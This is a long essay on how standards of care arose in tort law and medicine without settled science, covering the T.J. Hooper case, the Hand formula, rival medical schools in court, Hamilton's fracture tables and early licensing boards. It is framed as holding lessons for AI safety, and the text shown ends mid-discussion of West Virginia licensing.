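# How standards of care formed in fields without consensus science, and what AI safety can learn

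## What a standard of care is and who sets it

A standard of care is the level of skill and precaution below which a practitioner counts as negligent. The term comes from tort law, the branch of law that lets people sue whoever harmed them. Lawyers have applied it to surgeons, tugboat owners, engineers and, recently, companies that build AI systems. Some standards of care formed in fields without settled science, where practitioners disagreed, sometimes for decades, about what caused the harm they were supposed to prevent. People continued to be injured and to sue while those disagreements lasted.

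Negligence means, roughly, harming someone by taking less care than one owed them. A person who sues for it has to prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant fell short of it, that the shortfall caused the harm, and that there was real harm to compensate. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road has been careless but owes nobody damages. In common-law countries, where judges build up much of the law case by case, the duty is very broad. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a duty to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not the parties have a contract. Court disputes are therefore often less about whether the defendant owed any care than about how much.

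### Reasonable care and the tugs without radios

For most activities, the standard of care is the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. Law teachers commonly trace the modern version to Vaughan v. Menlove, an 1837 English case that Hurwitz and Lu (2026) retell in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*. A man kept a stack of hay that his neighbours repeatedly told him was a fire risk, but he thought they were wrong. The hay caught fire by itself, the fire damaged buildings nearby, and he had to pay. His sincerity was no defence, and nobody had to explain why hay heats up, because the test is what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, and such a person would have listened to the neighbours.

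The neighbours' advice in that case stood for custom, meaning what practitioners in a field ordinarily do. Custom is harder to rely on when it may itself be careless, or when it is unclear whether a custom exists. The standard example is The T.J. Hooper, which an American appeal court decided in 1932.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads, Virginia, heading north, each towing three barges of coal. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that stretch of coast, around midnight on the 8th. By noon the next day both were in a gale off New Jersey, and on the 10th the last barge in each tow sank. Four other tugs with similar tows had put in at the breakwater on the 8th. A government station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day, and the three masters from those tugs who testified had all received weather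 reports by radio. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had brought their own radios, one of them home-made, but neither worked properly. Asked whether the reports would have made them put in at the breakwater, one captain answered "quite likely", though he later hedged, and the other answered "certainly".

No statute required the tugs in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp* to carry radio receivers, but the trial judge, Coxe, found the owner at fault for not supplying them, relying on custom. One captain had testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had radios, and Coxe thought the practice close to universal. The appeal court upheld the result, but Judge Learned Hand, whose opinion is in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), looked at whether owners supplied the sets. Only one towing line did, so he concluded that there was "no custom at all". He still held the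 tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts therefore have the last word, and some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

That last sentence is the famous one, and it goes further than the case did. Hand was not striking down a settled custom of sailing without radios. Some tugs had them and some did not, and with the trade split he thought it enough to side with the owners and captains who had thought a radio necessary. A decent set cost little and was fairly reliable. For a slow tow strung out over half a mile, it gave warnings that the master could get in no other way. On a strict reading, then, the court decided only that when a trade is divided over a cheap and useful precaution, judges may side with the people who take it. (Strictly,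 too, the court called the tugs "unseaworthy", an admiralty term, though the case is now a fixture of negligence courses.)

Later courts have adopted the broad version. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American cases involving technology and found that judges almost never treat compliance with an industry standard as conclusive, and rarely treat a departure from one as enough on its own to prove negligence. Custom is still evidence, often strong, of what a careful person would do.

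Fifteen years after the *Hooper* case Hand put the weighing into algebra, in another dispute about a barge, United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

B < P × L.

More exactly, the right-hand side should be the expected loss that the precaution would prevent, since few precautions reduce the risk to zero. Courts seldom do this calculation and mostly could not, but the inequality helps identify what people might be disagreeing about. A theory of why accidents happen affects the inequality only when it changes someone's estimate of P or of how far the precaution would lower it.

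### The professional standard

Following custom traditionally protected doctors more than tug owners. Peters (2024) reports that legal scholars throughout the twentieth century agreed that customary practice set the standard in medical cases. He quotes the treatise writer William Prosser, who called this a privilege "usually emphatically denied to other groups". Under the traditional rule, a doctor who proved that every other doctor did the same had more or less won the case, while a tug owner who proves the same about other owners has only offered some evidence.

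According to LSU Law, legislatures write the rules of the road and lay jurors can tell when a driver has broken them, but courts leave professional standards to the professions. They do so because jurors don't know what careful professional work looks like in, for example, a bowel resection. In medicine, the usual test is how similarly qualified practitioners would have managed the patient in the same or similar circumstances. Other doctors testify as experts about what those practitioners would have done, and if the profession has written a consensus document, that document sets the standard. Where the profession is divided, further rules protect a doctor who follows a recognised school or a respectable minority.

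A profession can lag just as a towing trade can. In Helling v. Carey (1974), which Go Syfert lists among the cases related to the *Hooper*, ophthalmologists' standard practice was not to give patients under forty routine pressure tests for glaucoma. The Washington Supreme Court still held the defendants negligent as a matter of law.

The written doctrine has since moved some way in that direction. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, finished a Restatement of medical malpractice. Courts often follow the Institute's Restatements but don't have to. According to UNLV Law's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, this one adopts a "reasonable physician" test, which custom informs but does not determine. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because doctors' opinions of one another's competence still count for a great deal. The wording in Healthcare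 Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) defines reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers".

### Who can set a standard

Courts rule after someone has been harmed, and only on the case before them. Several other bodies can set a standard of care before a court does.

Legislatures can write a precaution into law. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive proof of negligence, while obeying the statute is usually necessary but not sufficient to meet the standard of care. Licensing boards decide who may practise, and they can discipline a practitioner without waiting for a lawsuit. Professional societies have little power over non-members, but the experts who testify in court read and cite their guidelines. Insurers can refuse to cover anyone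 who skips a precaution, or charge them more, so a shipowner who needs insurance to sail may care more about the policy conditions than about Learned Hand's opinions.

These bodies borrow from each other. According to Hurwitz and Lu, an American railroad trade association, the Master Car Builders, developed technical standards for couplers and brakes, federal law incorporated such standards, and courts then treated them as a minimum. Courts can also change how professionals work. When Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895, many doctors thought them closer to a toy than a tool. By 1897, American judges had begun to admit X-ray pictures as evidence in injury cases. Surgeons were soon advised to take them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves against lawsuits, and the practice became standard.

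### Agreement without a theory

A trade can have a standard of care even if its members disagree about what causes the harm they are guarding against. Take an invented case in which flour mills in a valley occasionally burn down, and three millers have argued for years about why. Abel blames dust in the air, Brand blames bearings that run hot, and Cole thinks damp grain heats up in heaps, as hay does. All three sweep their floors every night: Abel to get rid of dust, Brand to keep chaff out of the bearings, and Cole because spilled grain goes damp. A fourth miller, Dunn, never sweeps, and a fire at his mill spreads to a neighbour's barn. Abel, Brand and Cole can all testify that no competent miller leaves a floor in that state, which gives the court a standard of care without settling what causes mill fires.

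To win, the neighbour must still prove that the dirty floor caused this fire, and the three witnesses will disagree about that. In the *Hooper* case, the captains' own answers provided the evidence of causation.

"Disagreement" covers several things here, and they need separating:

- **Why harm happens.** This is the quarrel over dust, bearings and damp.
- **What to do about it.** Two millers who both blame dust may still differ over whether to install fans or ban lamps.
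- **How to tell whether it worked.** Fires are rare, so a miller who counts fires may wait a lifetime for an answer. A miller who measures the dust on a beam gets one tomorrow, though Brand will say it is an answer to the wrong question.
- **How large the danger is.** One miller expects a fire every ten years and another every hundred, or one fears for a single mill and another for the whole street.

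Hand's inequality suggests that a dispute about the size of a danger changes what people do only when the price of a precaution falls between their estimates of what it is worth. Say a fire costs £2,000. Abel believes that sweeping lowers the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100, which makes it worth £20 a year. Brand believes the figure is 1 in 1,000, which makes it worth £2. If sweeping costs £1 a year, they both sweep, although their estimates differ tenfold. If they expect the same reductions from a night watchman who costs £10 a year, only Abel hires one.

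The legal scholar Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, called this kind of convergence an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. Judges have to decide cases together while holding different views of justice, and Sunstein argued that they manage it by agreeing on the result and on a narrow, low-level reason for it, and leaving the deeper principle alone. Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) used the example of a speed limit, in which people can accept that 60 miles an hour is sensible, and that it applies to Jones, without having much of a theory of punishment.

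The lectures also describe a looser, opposite kind of agreement, in which people accept a general phrase but disagree about what it covers. Legislators who create an agency, for example, may agree to require that its rules be "reasonable" or leave "a margin of safety", and let someone else decide what that means. "Reasonable care" is another such phrase. Nobody opposes it, but a miller cannot tell from it whether to sweep. A trade has a usable standard only once its members agree on specific practices such as sweeping.

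The main objection is that such agreement can be shallow. Sunstein granted that it has "obvious disadvantages", and Stix and Maas (2021), who want AI policy researchers to use the idea, describe three in *Bridging the Gap*. The parties never examined their differences, so they may not know where the agreement stops, and it can collapse when a new question comes up. An early deal can also cut short a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. Or the parties may settle on a principle so vague that it commits them to nothing, and so give up the debate without getting any action in return.

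The millers are exposed to the first two. When a salesman arrives with a ventilating fan, they have no shared basis for judging it. Worse, they have never discussed how to sweep. If Abel is right about dust, dry sweeping by lamplight raises the kind of cloud that explodes, and the precaution they all endorse creates the most dangerous few minutes of the day. Unlike Sunstein's judges, who mostly differed over values, the millers differ over a matter of fact, so agreeing on a precaution does not ensure that it prevents fires.

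Still, they have to run their mills tonight, and waiting for the theory is also a choice about risk. Stix and Maas recommend this kind of agreement when the underlying dispute seems unlikely to end soon and the practical need is urgent, though they admit that people can dispute both judgments. Doctors and engineers have been in this position before, so we can partly learn from history how much a field can settle in it. Which of the four disagreements kept them from reaching a shared standard, and which only shaped what the standard contained?

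## How courts judged doctors of rival schools

American doctors in the 1840s disagreed about what disease was, how to treat it and how to tell whether a treatment had worked. They belonged to schools, or sects, each with its own theory and drugs, and patients moved fairly freely between the schools.

Regular physicians were the orthodox school and by far the largest. Many still thought of illness as an imbalance in the whole body, and they treated it by bleeding, blistering, and purging with calomel, a mercury compound, all of which had obvious effects. Their rivals called them allopaths, a name they resented. A Buffalo journal's *Editorial Department* quoted a speaker who insisted to the American Medical Association, "We are simply regular practitioners of medicine."

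The botanics mostly followed Samuel Thomson, a New Hampshire farmer who taught that cold caused disease and that restoring the body's heat cured it. They used steam baths, cayenne pepper and lobelia, a plant that makes people vomit, and they considered mineral drugs poisonous. Homeopaths followed the German physician Samuel Hahnemann. He taught that a substance that causes symptoms in a healthy person will cure the same symptoms in a sick one, and that diluting it enormously makes it work better. The eclectics had no single theory. They used whatever seemed to help patients, mostly plant remedies, and avoided bleeding and mercury.

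A botanic doctor who gave calomel would have violated botanic standards, but a regular doctor might have been expected to give it. When a patient sued, the court had to choose which school's standards to apply.

### Bowman v. Woods

The Iowa Supreme Court made that choice in 1848. A botanic physician named Bowman had attended a woman in childbirth. About thirty-six hours after the delivery, a consultant, Dr Coffin, found the placenta still inside her and her bladder distended because nobody had emptied it since the birth. She was prostrate from the labour and loss of blood. Coffin testified that Bowman should have dealt with the placenta and bladder much sooner, and that the delay was likely to cause puerperal fever, an infection that killed many women after childbirth. Several other physicians agreed. Bowman offered to prove that he was a botanic, and that botanics wait for nature to expel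 the placenta because they think it improper to remove it. The trial judge refused to hear this evidence, and the jury awarded fifty dollars in damages.

In *Bowman v. Woods*, Judge Greene reversed the judgment. He reasoned first that Iowa law favoured no school of medicine, and "as no system is upheld, none is prohibited". He granted that regular medicine had been advancing as a science for centuries, but said the law had never made it the test for doctors of other schools.

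His second reason was consent. Someone who hires a botanic has no right to expect a regular physician's treatment, because the law does not require a man to do more than he undertakes. For support Greene turned to Joseph Story's treatise on bailments, which describes two customers with only themselves to blame. One knowingly hires a maker of common mats to embroider a fine carpet. The other takes his diseased eyes to a farrier, who treats them as he would a horse's, and goes blind. Neither comparison flatters botanic medicine, and Greene did not much admire it. He lamented that so many citizens trusted their lives to "novices and empirics", but he thought that only public opinion and the legislature could do much about it. He also cited an old Massachusetts case in which a healer killed a patient with lobelia and escaped conviction because he had honestly meant to cure him. (The healer was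 Samuel Thomson.)

Under this "school rule", a court judges a doctor by the standards of the school he professes to follow. But Greene held that every practitioner, of any school, implicitly promises ordinary care and skill, and remains liable for gross carelessness. Bowman would have a defence only if he could show that the patient had employed him as a botanic and that he had delivered the child with what botanics considered ordinary skill. His excluded evidence dealt only with the placenta. In Greene's account, Bowman gave no botanic reason for leaving the woman's bladder full, and the court did not separate the two complaints.

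The trial judge had also excluded the botanics' standard textbooks, following the usual English practice. Greene thought that was wrong too. He reasoned that if a witness may quote a book from memory, the book itself is better evidence of what its author believed. Admitting textbooks mattered a good deal for a small school, because a jury could then check what botanics required against something written before the lawsuit.

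The argument from consent is weaker than the argument from neutrality because it assumes that patients understood the theories they were choosing between. A woman in labour, for example, had little time to compare them. The argument from neutrality works only if courts can define a school, since otherwise any quack could claim to be his own school. In Nelson v. Harrington (1888), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a clairvoyant who diagnosed patients in a trance did not belong to a school, because a school must have rules and principles that guide all its members.

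### Where the rule stopped

Seventy years after Bowman, Iowa judges were still applying the rule. In 1911, nine-year-old Marjorie Van Sickle died under the care of a homeopath named Doolittle, and the administrator of her estate sued. Doolittle's medicines contained one part drug to 999 parts alcohol and water. Meis, a regular physician, testified at the trial that they would have had no effect on a child her age in the doses she received. Counsel then asked whether she should have had medicine with some physiological effect. Meis admitted that he did not know "the homeopathic way", and then answered yes.

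In *Van Sickle v. Doolittle* (1918), the Iowa Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Doolittle because a witness, Meis, should not have been allowed to answer a question about the treatment. Meis had meant to show that the treatment was worthless. But a homeopath with 28 years' experience had testified that his school treated symptoms with doses too small to ever produce a physiological effect. By the homeopath's account, Meis's answer showed only that the treatment was homeopathic.

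The judges also noted that homeopaths and regulars did not differ much in anatomy, physiology, chemistry, pathology, surgery or obstetrics, but differed "somewhat radically" over medicines and how to give them. So the school rule mattered mainly in drug treatment. Another complaint against Doolittle, that he visited too seldom and came too slowly when called, had little to do with either school's theory.

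The same court had already decided a case about a skill common to all schools. Tucker had treated a patient's appendicitis with X-rays and severely burned his abdomen. Physicians of another school testified that X-rays were not a proper treatment for appendicitis, and Tucker objected that they had no standing to judge him. But the trial court had asked the jury only whether he was negligent in how he used the machine. In *Shockley v. Tucker*, McClain (1905) wrote that handling the machine safely was a matter of scientific skill that did not depend on a doctor's school, and that no school's theory called for burning the patient. Witnesses had explained that the danger depended on the length of the exposure and the distance from the machine, and McClain thought the burn itself was some evidence of bad treatment. Tucker still won his appeal, because a witness had told the jury about treating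 burns on two of his other patients, which the jury should not have heard.

Courts therefore judged a doctor's choice of treatment by the standards of his school, and his care in carrying it out by the common standard. This distinction works for the use of an X-ray machine, but it is harder to draw in Bowman's case because his chosen treatment was to leave the placenta alone.

### Broken bones

Between about 1835 and 1865, roughly 70 to 90 per cent of malpractice suits concerned fractures and dislocations that had healed crooked, short or stiff, and had little to do with rival theories of disease. Nahed, Babu and colleagues (2012) report in *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine* that the number of malpractice cases reaching state appellate courts rose by more than 950 per cent between 1840 and 1860, roughly ten times the growth of the population. Appeals are an unrepresentative sample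 of lawsuits and the count began very low, but it is clear enough that malpractice suits became more common.

Whatever they believed about fevers, surgeons and patients agreed on what a mended leg should look like, and they could check the result. Healio (2008) suggests, as one hypothesis among many, that orthopedic cases shaped American malpractice law because their outcomes are so easy to measure. The better surgeons had also begun to save limbs that others would have amputated, and a patient whose saved leg healed crooked could show it to a jury.

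The Cortlandville case, from upstate New York, began with one of those choices. On 4 July 1839 a scaffold gave way under William Smith, and the fall broke both bones of his lower leg and drove one through the skin. Shipman, the surgeon who first set the leg, describes the case in *A Report of the Facts and Circumstances* (1841). The next day Smith went to the almshouse, where Drs Goodyear and Hyde took over. Nine days after the accident they called Shipman in to help them amputate. He found nearly two inches of dead, dark bone sticking out of the wound, but Smith had no fever and a good pulse. Goodyear and Hyde wanted to amputate at once, citing Smith's age, his drinking, the weather and the risk of fever. Shipman and two others saw no reason to. Ten days later Smith got permission to choose his own surgeon and sent for Shipman, who sawed off about an inch of dead bone and splinted the leg.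 Smith was working again by spring.

Smith sued Goodyear and Hyde, and the case was tried in March 1841. *Cases of Fractures*, which recounts the trial from the defence's side, reports that Smith's own witness, the almshouse nurse, undermined the charge of neglect by testifying that the doctors had visited and dressed the limb every day. The experts disagreed about the treatment. Two professors from Geneva Medical College defended it, and one of them, the surgeon Frank Hamilton, said that after the first dressing he could not have treated the case better himself. Smith's lawyers withdrew the suit. A medical journal's reviewer was appalled, and wrote that with such teachers in the district he would not be surprised by suits for "mal-teaching".

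Everyone in that quarrel was a regular physician, so the school rule could not settle it. They disagreed about what to do and, to some extent, about what a surgeon could expect to achieve. The second disagreement mattered more in court. *Trial for Malpractice* (1845) reports Tims v. White, a case from Erie County, New York, in which a broken thigh had healed an inch short. Most of the medical witnesses called the treatment judicious, but for the second time the jury could not agree on a verdict. Hamilton also testified, and a newspaper reported him as saying that he had never made a broken limb as long as the sound one. *Correction* (1845) records that he wrote in to limit this statement to oblique fractures of the adult thigh.

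A year later six leading surgeons said much the same in a New York case. The patient was 64, and his shattered thigh had shortened by two inches or a little more as it healed. *Suit for Mal-practice* (1846) reprints the testimony. Valentine Mott said that some shortening follows a broken thigh even in the most favourable circumstances, and Dr Cheesman said he had never known an exception. The defendant was acquitted. The journal added that many less distinguished surgeons claimed never to produce a short leg, so they were always ready to testify against a neighbour who had.

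### Hamilton counts the results

Hamilton set out to replace such recollections with measurements. *Prof. Hamilton's Fracture Tables* (1849) summarises his first tables, which covered 136 fractures. They included fifteen adults who had broken the shaft of the thighbone, two of whom had recovered perfectly. An enlarged edition in 1853 analysed 461 cases. In a note to the journal that announced the book in *Dr. Hamilton's Fracture Tables* (1853), he said that he had measured every limb himself and included only patients whom regular surgeons had treated. His "sole purpose", he wrote, was to correct "the tide of prosecutions against surgeons".

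A review of the *Fracture Tables* (1853) reprints his summary, which gives these results for the commonest injuries:

| Broken bone | Cases | Healed perfectly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh | 73 | 14 | 19% |
| Both bones of the lower leg | 73 | 23 | 32% |
| Collarbone | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| Upper arm | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Both bones of the forearm | 34 | 25 | 74% |

The reviewer thought that surgeons who remembered ten or twenty perfect legs had mostly deceived themselves, because they had not measured the legs or had stopped seeing the patient before the limp appeared.

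Hamilton's figures imply that a jury could infer almost nothing about a surgeon's care from a short leg alone. By his count, ordinary treatment by regular surgeons left a broken thigh imperfect in 59 of 73 cases, or 81 per cent. Even if careless treatment always left the thigh imperfect, a bad result would be only 1/0.81, or about 1.2, times as likely after careless treatment as after ordinary treatment. A crooked forearm was real evidence against a surgeon. When both bones were broken, ordinary treatment left the forearm imperfect in 9 of 34 cases, so on the same assumption the ratio is 3.8.

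The baseline had two limitations. First, it depended on someone's judgment of which results were imperfect. A reviewer in *Bibliographical Notices* asked whether a surgeon should call a limb deformed if the fault was visible only on the boiled bone after death, or only if it had disfigured or hampered the living patient. Second, the baseline recorded what regular surgeons did achieve, which may have been well short of what they could have achieved, so a court that relied on it was still judging by customary practice.

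Still, a plaintiff's lawyer could also use the statistics that surgeons collected, even rough ones. *The Transactions of the American Medical Association* (1858), a review of Hamilton's later report on deformities, gives the average shortening of broken thighs for each apparatus. It was a little under three-quarters of an inch with a straight splint, and an inch and a quarter with the double inclined plane, a frame that held the knee bent. Goodyear and Hyde had used the inclined plane on Smith's lower leg. White had used it on Tims's thigh, and most of the medical witnesses in that case called it the better apparatus. The comparison was rough, since surgeons may have put the worst breaks on the plane, and only seven patients with simple fractures were known to have been treated with it.

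### Whether the tables reduced lawsuits

A reviewer of Hamilton's textbook, *A Practical Treatise on Fractures and Dislocations* (1860), wrote that "the mania for malpractice suits visibly diminished" once Hamilton's tables reached the courts. Local accounts give this some support. A Buffalo editor reported in *Legal Liabilities of Physicians and Surgeons* (1866) that such suits had become so rare there that they would be unknown if outsiders did not bring them in. In *Addresses at the Alumni Reunion*, Potter (1899) remembered Hamilton as the strongest medical witness he had ever seen, said his measuring tape terrified lawyers, and credited him with ending malpractice suits in western New York.

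The rest of the evidence weakens the claim. In 1855, six years after his first tables, Hamilton told the American Medical Association that prosecutions were so frequent that some surgeons refused to treat fractures. In 1878, *Suits for Malpractice, so Common as to Constitute an Epidemic* placed the centre of New York State's epidemic in Chautauqua County. That county is in western New York, where Potter thought Hamilton had ended the suits. These writers were all doctors praising a colleague or complaining about juries, and none of them counted lawsuits. It seems most likely that Hamilton's testimony discouraged suits around Buffalo for some years, and that nobody showed a wider or lasting fall.

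The tables changed how doctors defended themselves. In *Civil Malpractice*, an 1873 report to an Illinois medical society, McClelland used Hamilton's averages to answer the usual allegation of "shortening". In *Suit for Malpractice* (1870), a surgeon described his own trial, where he had shown the court that his patient's leg was short by as little as anyone could expect after such an oblique break. Juries did not always accept medical testimony. In the Buffalo case of 1866, the jury awarded fifty dollars to a woman with a stiff wrist, though nearly all the medical witnesses blamed the injury rather than the treatment. Hamilton had told the Association, in remarks printed in *Correction* (1855), that some jurors took unanimous medical testimony for a conspiracy. He mostly blamed surgeons who had "claimed too much" and whose patients had believed them.

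### From schools to respectable minorities

After the rival schools faded, courts adapted the old rule to disagreements within a single profession. Under the respectable minority rule, a doctor is not negligent merely for using a method that most practitioners reject, if enough reputable ones accept it. Pennsylvania calls its version the "two schools of thought" doctrine. Its judges quoted an older warning that the jury must not decide which school is best, and applied it to surgeons who disagreed about a technique.

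Courts found it hard to decide how much support a treatment needed from other doctors. In November 1979 Dr John Chidester operated on Billy Jones's leg, using a tourniquet to keep blood out of the way. Afterwards Jones had nerve damage and a drop foot. Experts disagreed about the tourniquet. The trial judge told the jury that Chidester was not liable if "a reputable and respected body of medical experts" supported his treatment, and the jury found for him. Jones appealed, arguing that the test was whether a "considerable number" of doctors supported it.

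Justice Papadakos (1992), in *Jones v. Chidester*, found that Pennsylvania's precedents had wavered for seventy years between requiring a "considerable number" of supporters and requiring "respectable" ones, and that most other states preferred some version of "respectable". He still chose "considerable number" and ordered a new trial. Because the doctrine is a complete defence, he thought the support of a small minority of sympathetic doctors could not be enough. The defendant has to prove that the treatment's supporters are both respected, as a test of quality, and numerous, as a test of general acceptance, though they need not be a majority. Papadakos declined to say how many make a considerable number and left that to the jury. Justice Zappala agreed with the test but thought a judge should apply it.

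Brown (1993), in *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, argued that the court had chosen between two tests that both depend on how many doctors agree with the defendant. Papadakos had explained in a telephone interview that under the "respectable" test a doctor might escape liability by finding one respected colleague who agreed with him. Brown preferred the Texas rule in Hood v. Phillips (1977), which asks what a reasonable and prudent doctor would have done in the circumstances. The Texas judges did not want jurors to think that a poll of the profession determines what counts as malpractice, and they wanted to leave room for experiment. Those reasons are fair, but jurors would still have to rely on doctors to tell them what a prudent doctor would do about a tourniquet.

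English law adopted a qualitative test in 1957. John Bolam, a patient at a London mental hospital, had electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant and with very little physical restraint, and the convulsions fractured his hip sockets. Some psychiatrists always gave relaxants. Others thought the drugs carried a small risk of death, and some believed that holding a patient down made fractures more likely. In Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee, Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice accepted by "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art", even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital. The test sets no minimum size for this body, and in De Freitas v O'Brien (1995) the Court of Appeal accepted a handful of specialist spinal surgeons as one.

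### Whether such rules shelter bad practice

All these rules let doctors decide what counts as negligence, and people saw the danger early. In January 1842, while the Smith case still rankled, the Cortland County Medical Society voted to expel any member who instigated a malpractice suit against another, unless two-thirds of the members present had first declared the treatment malpractice. M. Goodyear, apparently one of the two defendants in the Smith case, signed the minutes as president. The Philadelphia *Medical Examiner* complained in an *Editorial* (1842) that such votes made the public think doctors were "disposed to screen each other".

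The school rule also limited who could testify. According to LSU Law's *Schools of Practice*, doctors did not want to testify against their colleagues but were happy to call their competitors incompetent. Courts responded by requiring an expert from the defendant's own school. This kept rivals from using lawsuits to destroy each other, but patients then had to find a witness among doctors who were reluctant to testify.

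In 1848, holding every healer to the regular doctors' standard would arguably have been worse. Judged by modern knowledge, Dr Coffin was right that thirty-six hours was far too long to leave a placenta. But a court that enforced the regular standard in childbirth would have had to enforce it for fevers too, which meant requiring bleeding and mercury, and the botanics were right to refuse those. Even in Bowman's case, the regulars' remedy had a danger that none of them appreciated, because doctors who did not wash their hands could carry puerperal fever into the womb. Judges who could not tell which school was right about which treatment had good reason not to choose between them.

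That defence weakens as evidence accumulates. By 1918 doctors had far better ways to find out whether a thousandfold dilution helps a dying child, but the Iowa court still judged the girl's treatment by the beliefs of people who prescribed it. The modern rules have a similar weakness wherever a minority of doctors can cite its size or reputation without showing how its patients fare. Hamilton compiled his tables to protect surgeons, but they at least let outsiders compare the results of different methods.

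Courts have kept the power to reject a profession's own standard. American judges can override a custom, as Learned Hand said in the tugboat case and as the Washington court did with the glaucoma tests. In Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), the House of Lords added a similar check to Bolam by requiring that the responsible body's opinion have a logical basis and that its experts have weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected judges to reject professional opinion on that ground only rarely.

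## How rival schools of medicine came to share licensing

Before a state can license doctors, someone has to write down what a competent doctor knows. American courts had avoided that question by judging each doctor by the standards of his own school. Licensing examiners could not avoid it as easily, because they had to set questions for every candidate and mark the answers.

The earliest state licences demanded little. Sandvick (2008) reports in *Enforcing Medical Regulation in the United States 1875 to 1915* that thirteen states had some kind of medical licence in 1830 but only two did in 1850. Doctors lost little when states repealed the licensing laws. Mohr explains in *Tell Me Mohr* that a licence usually gave its holder only the right to sue for unpaid fees, and that those suits rarely succeeded. No state made it a crime to practise without a licence.

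Regular physicians blamed the licensing repeals on a public that disliked monopolies and distrusted education. Mohr thinks those feelings mattered less than the regulars' inability to show that their patients did better than anyone else's. Homeopaths had the better record in the epidemics of the 1840s and 1850s, and their patients took diluted drops instead of being purged. Legislators therefore had no basis for giving regulars an exclusive licence. The disagreement that blocked it was less about the causes of disease than about how to tell whether a treatment had worked.

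In 1847 regular physicians founded the American Medical Association. Doctors often called in a colleague to consult on difficult cases, but the Association's code of ethics ruled out as a consultant anyone "whose practice is based on an exclusive dogma" (quoted in Haller 2021, *Homeopathy's 'Crossovers' to Allopathic Medicine*). Regulars took this to cover homeopaths and other irregulars. State societies had to adopt the code to send delegates to the Association. In 1870 the Association told the Massachusetts society to expel its questionable members or lose its privileges. The society expelled several prominent doctors, which according to Sandvick mainly won the homeopaths public sympathy.

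The quarrel also made licensing laws harder to pass. Homeopaths and eclectics made up about 8,000 of the country's 62,000 doctors in 1870, according to Hamowy's *The Early Development of Medical Licensing Laws in the United States, 1875-1900* (1979), but this minority had colleges, journals and loyal patients. Legislators who heard two sets of doctors call each other quacks often refused to license anyone. Sandvick found that the early laws passed only in states where the doctors were willing to compromise.

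### Boards that the schools could share

Texas's new constitution forbade any law that preferred one school of medicine. An 1876 act therefore set up local examining boards but barred them from asking about therapeutics, the treatment of disease, which the schools disputed. The state's regulars still hoped that only they would benefit from an examination. But some districts put homeopaths on the boards, the regulars refused to serve with them, and the law fell into disuse.

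California (from 1878) and Kansas (from 1879) let each school run its own board. In Kansas, a candidate whom one board had found incompetent could apply to another. A court soon struck down the Kansas law because the legislature had given public powers to private medical societies.

Under an 1877 act, the governor of Illinois appointed a single seven-member licensing board, which came to include regulars, irregulars and laymen. A doctor could qualify with a diploma from a college "in good standing", by passing an examination, or by having already practised in the state for ten years. The board decided which colleges were in good standing based on their admission requirements, the branches of medicine they taught, the length of their courses and the amount of hospital teaching. A college could meet these conditions regardless of what it taught about drugs.

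An 1884 notice, *Report of the Illinois State Board of Health*, explained that the board had to license doctors "of whatever school" if their college met the standard. An 1883 editorial, *The State Board of Health of Illinois*, reported that the board had seen diplomas from 83 institutions. It had recognised 68 and rejected 15, some only conditionally. The 1884 notice added that California's separate eclectic board accepted many of the colleges that Illinois refused, which suggests one advantage of putting the schools on one board.

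When the Illinois law took effect, about 3,800 of the state's 7,400 practitioners had no medical degree. By 1890 only 575 practitioners without a degree were left. But a degree did not prove much about competence. The board caught a barber who had practised using a dead German doctor's diploma and had killed a woman and her baby in a botched delivery. He fled the state, enrolled in a medical college, and graduated in 1884.

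### Dr A and his examiners

The mixed board conflicted with the consultation ban. Gunn explained the difficulty in *The Doctorate Address*, delivered to the 1883 graduating class of Rush Medical College in Chicago, where he taught surgery. In his example, a young Dr A takes his diploma to the Illinois board and gets a licence whose signatories include two irregulars, Drs B and C. His first patient asks for a second opinion from Dr B. The Association's code requires Dr A to refuse to consult Dr B, even though Dr B has just certified him as fit to practise.

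Gunn made the same argument against the board's regular members, who routinely conferred with the irregulars B and C about applicants and public health. He asked how the Association could admit people who consulted irregulars about the health of thousands if it disciplined a doctor for consulting one about a single patient.

Gunn argued that anyone who served with irregulars on the board was recognising their schools, because the irregulars sat there as representatives of those schools. He had anticipated the objection that a doctor might trust an irregular's knowledge of anatomy and still not want his advice on a prescription. Gunn disliked what he called a "mongrel board" and thought the profession should never have asked the state for help. But he concluded that if state approval made an irregular acceptable as a fellow board member, it also made him acceptable as a colleague at the bedside.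 He told the students to obey the code until it changed.

New York's state medical society had already drawn the same conclusion. In 1882 it allowed its members to consult with any "legally qualified practitioners of medicine", so whether they could consult with a doctor now depended on his licence instead of his theory of medicine. The Association refused to seat the society's delegates that June.

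### Dent v. West Virginia

West Virginia's 1882 law offered doctors much the same three routes to a certificate as Illinois's. Doctors who qualified by diploma needed one from a reputable college "in the school of medicine to which the person desiring to practice belongs". Anyone who practised without a certificate risked a fine of $50 to $500, a jail sentence, or both.

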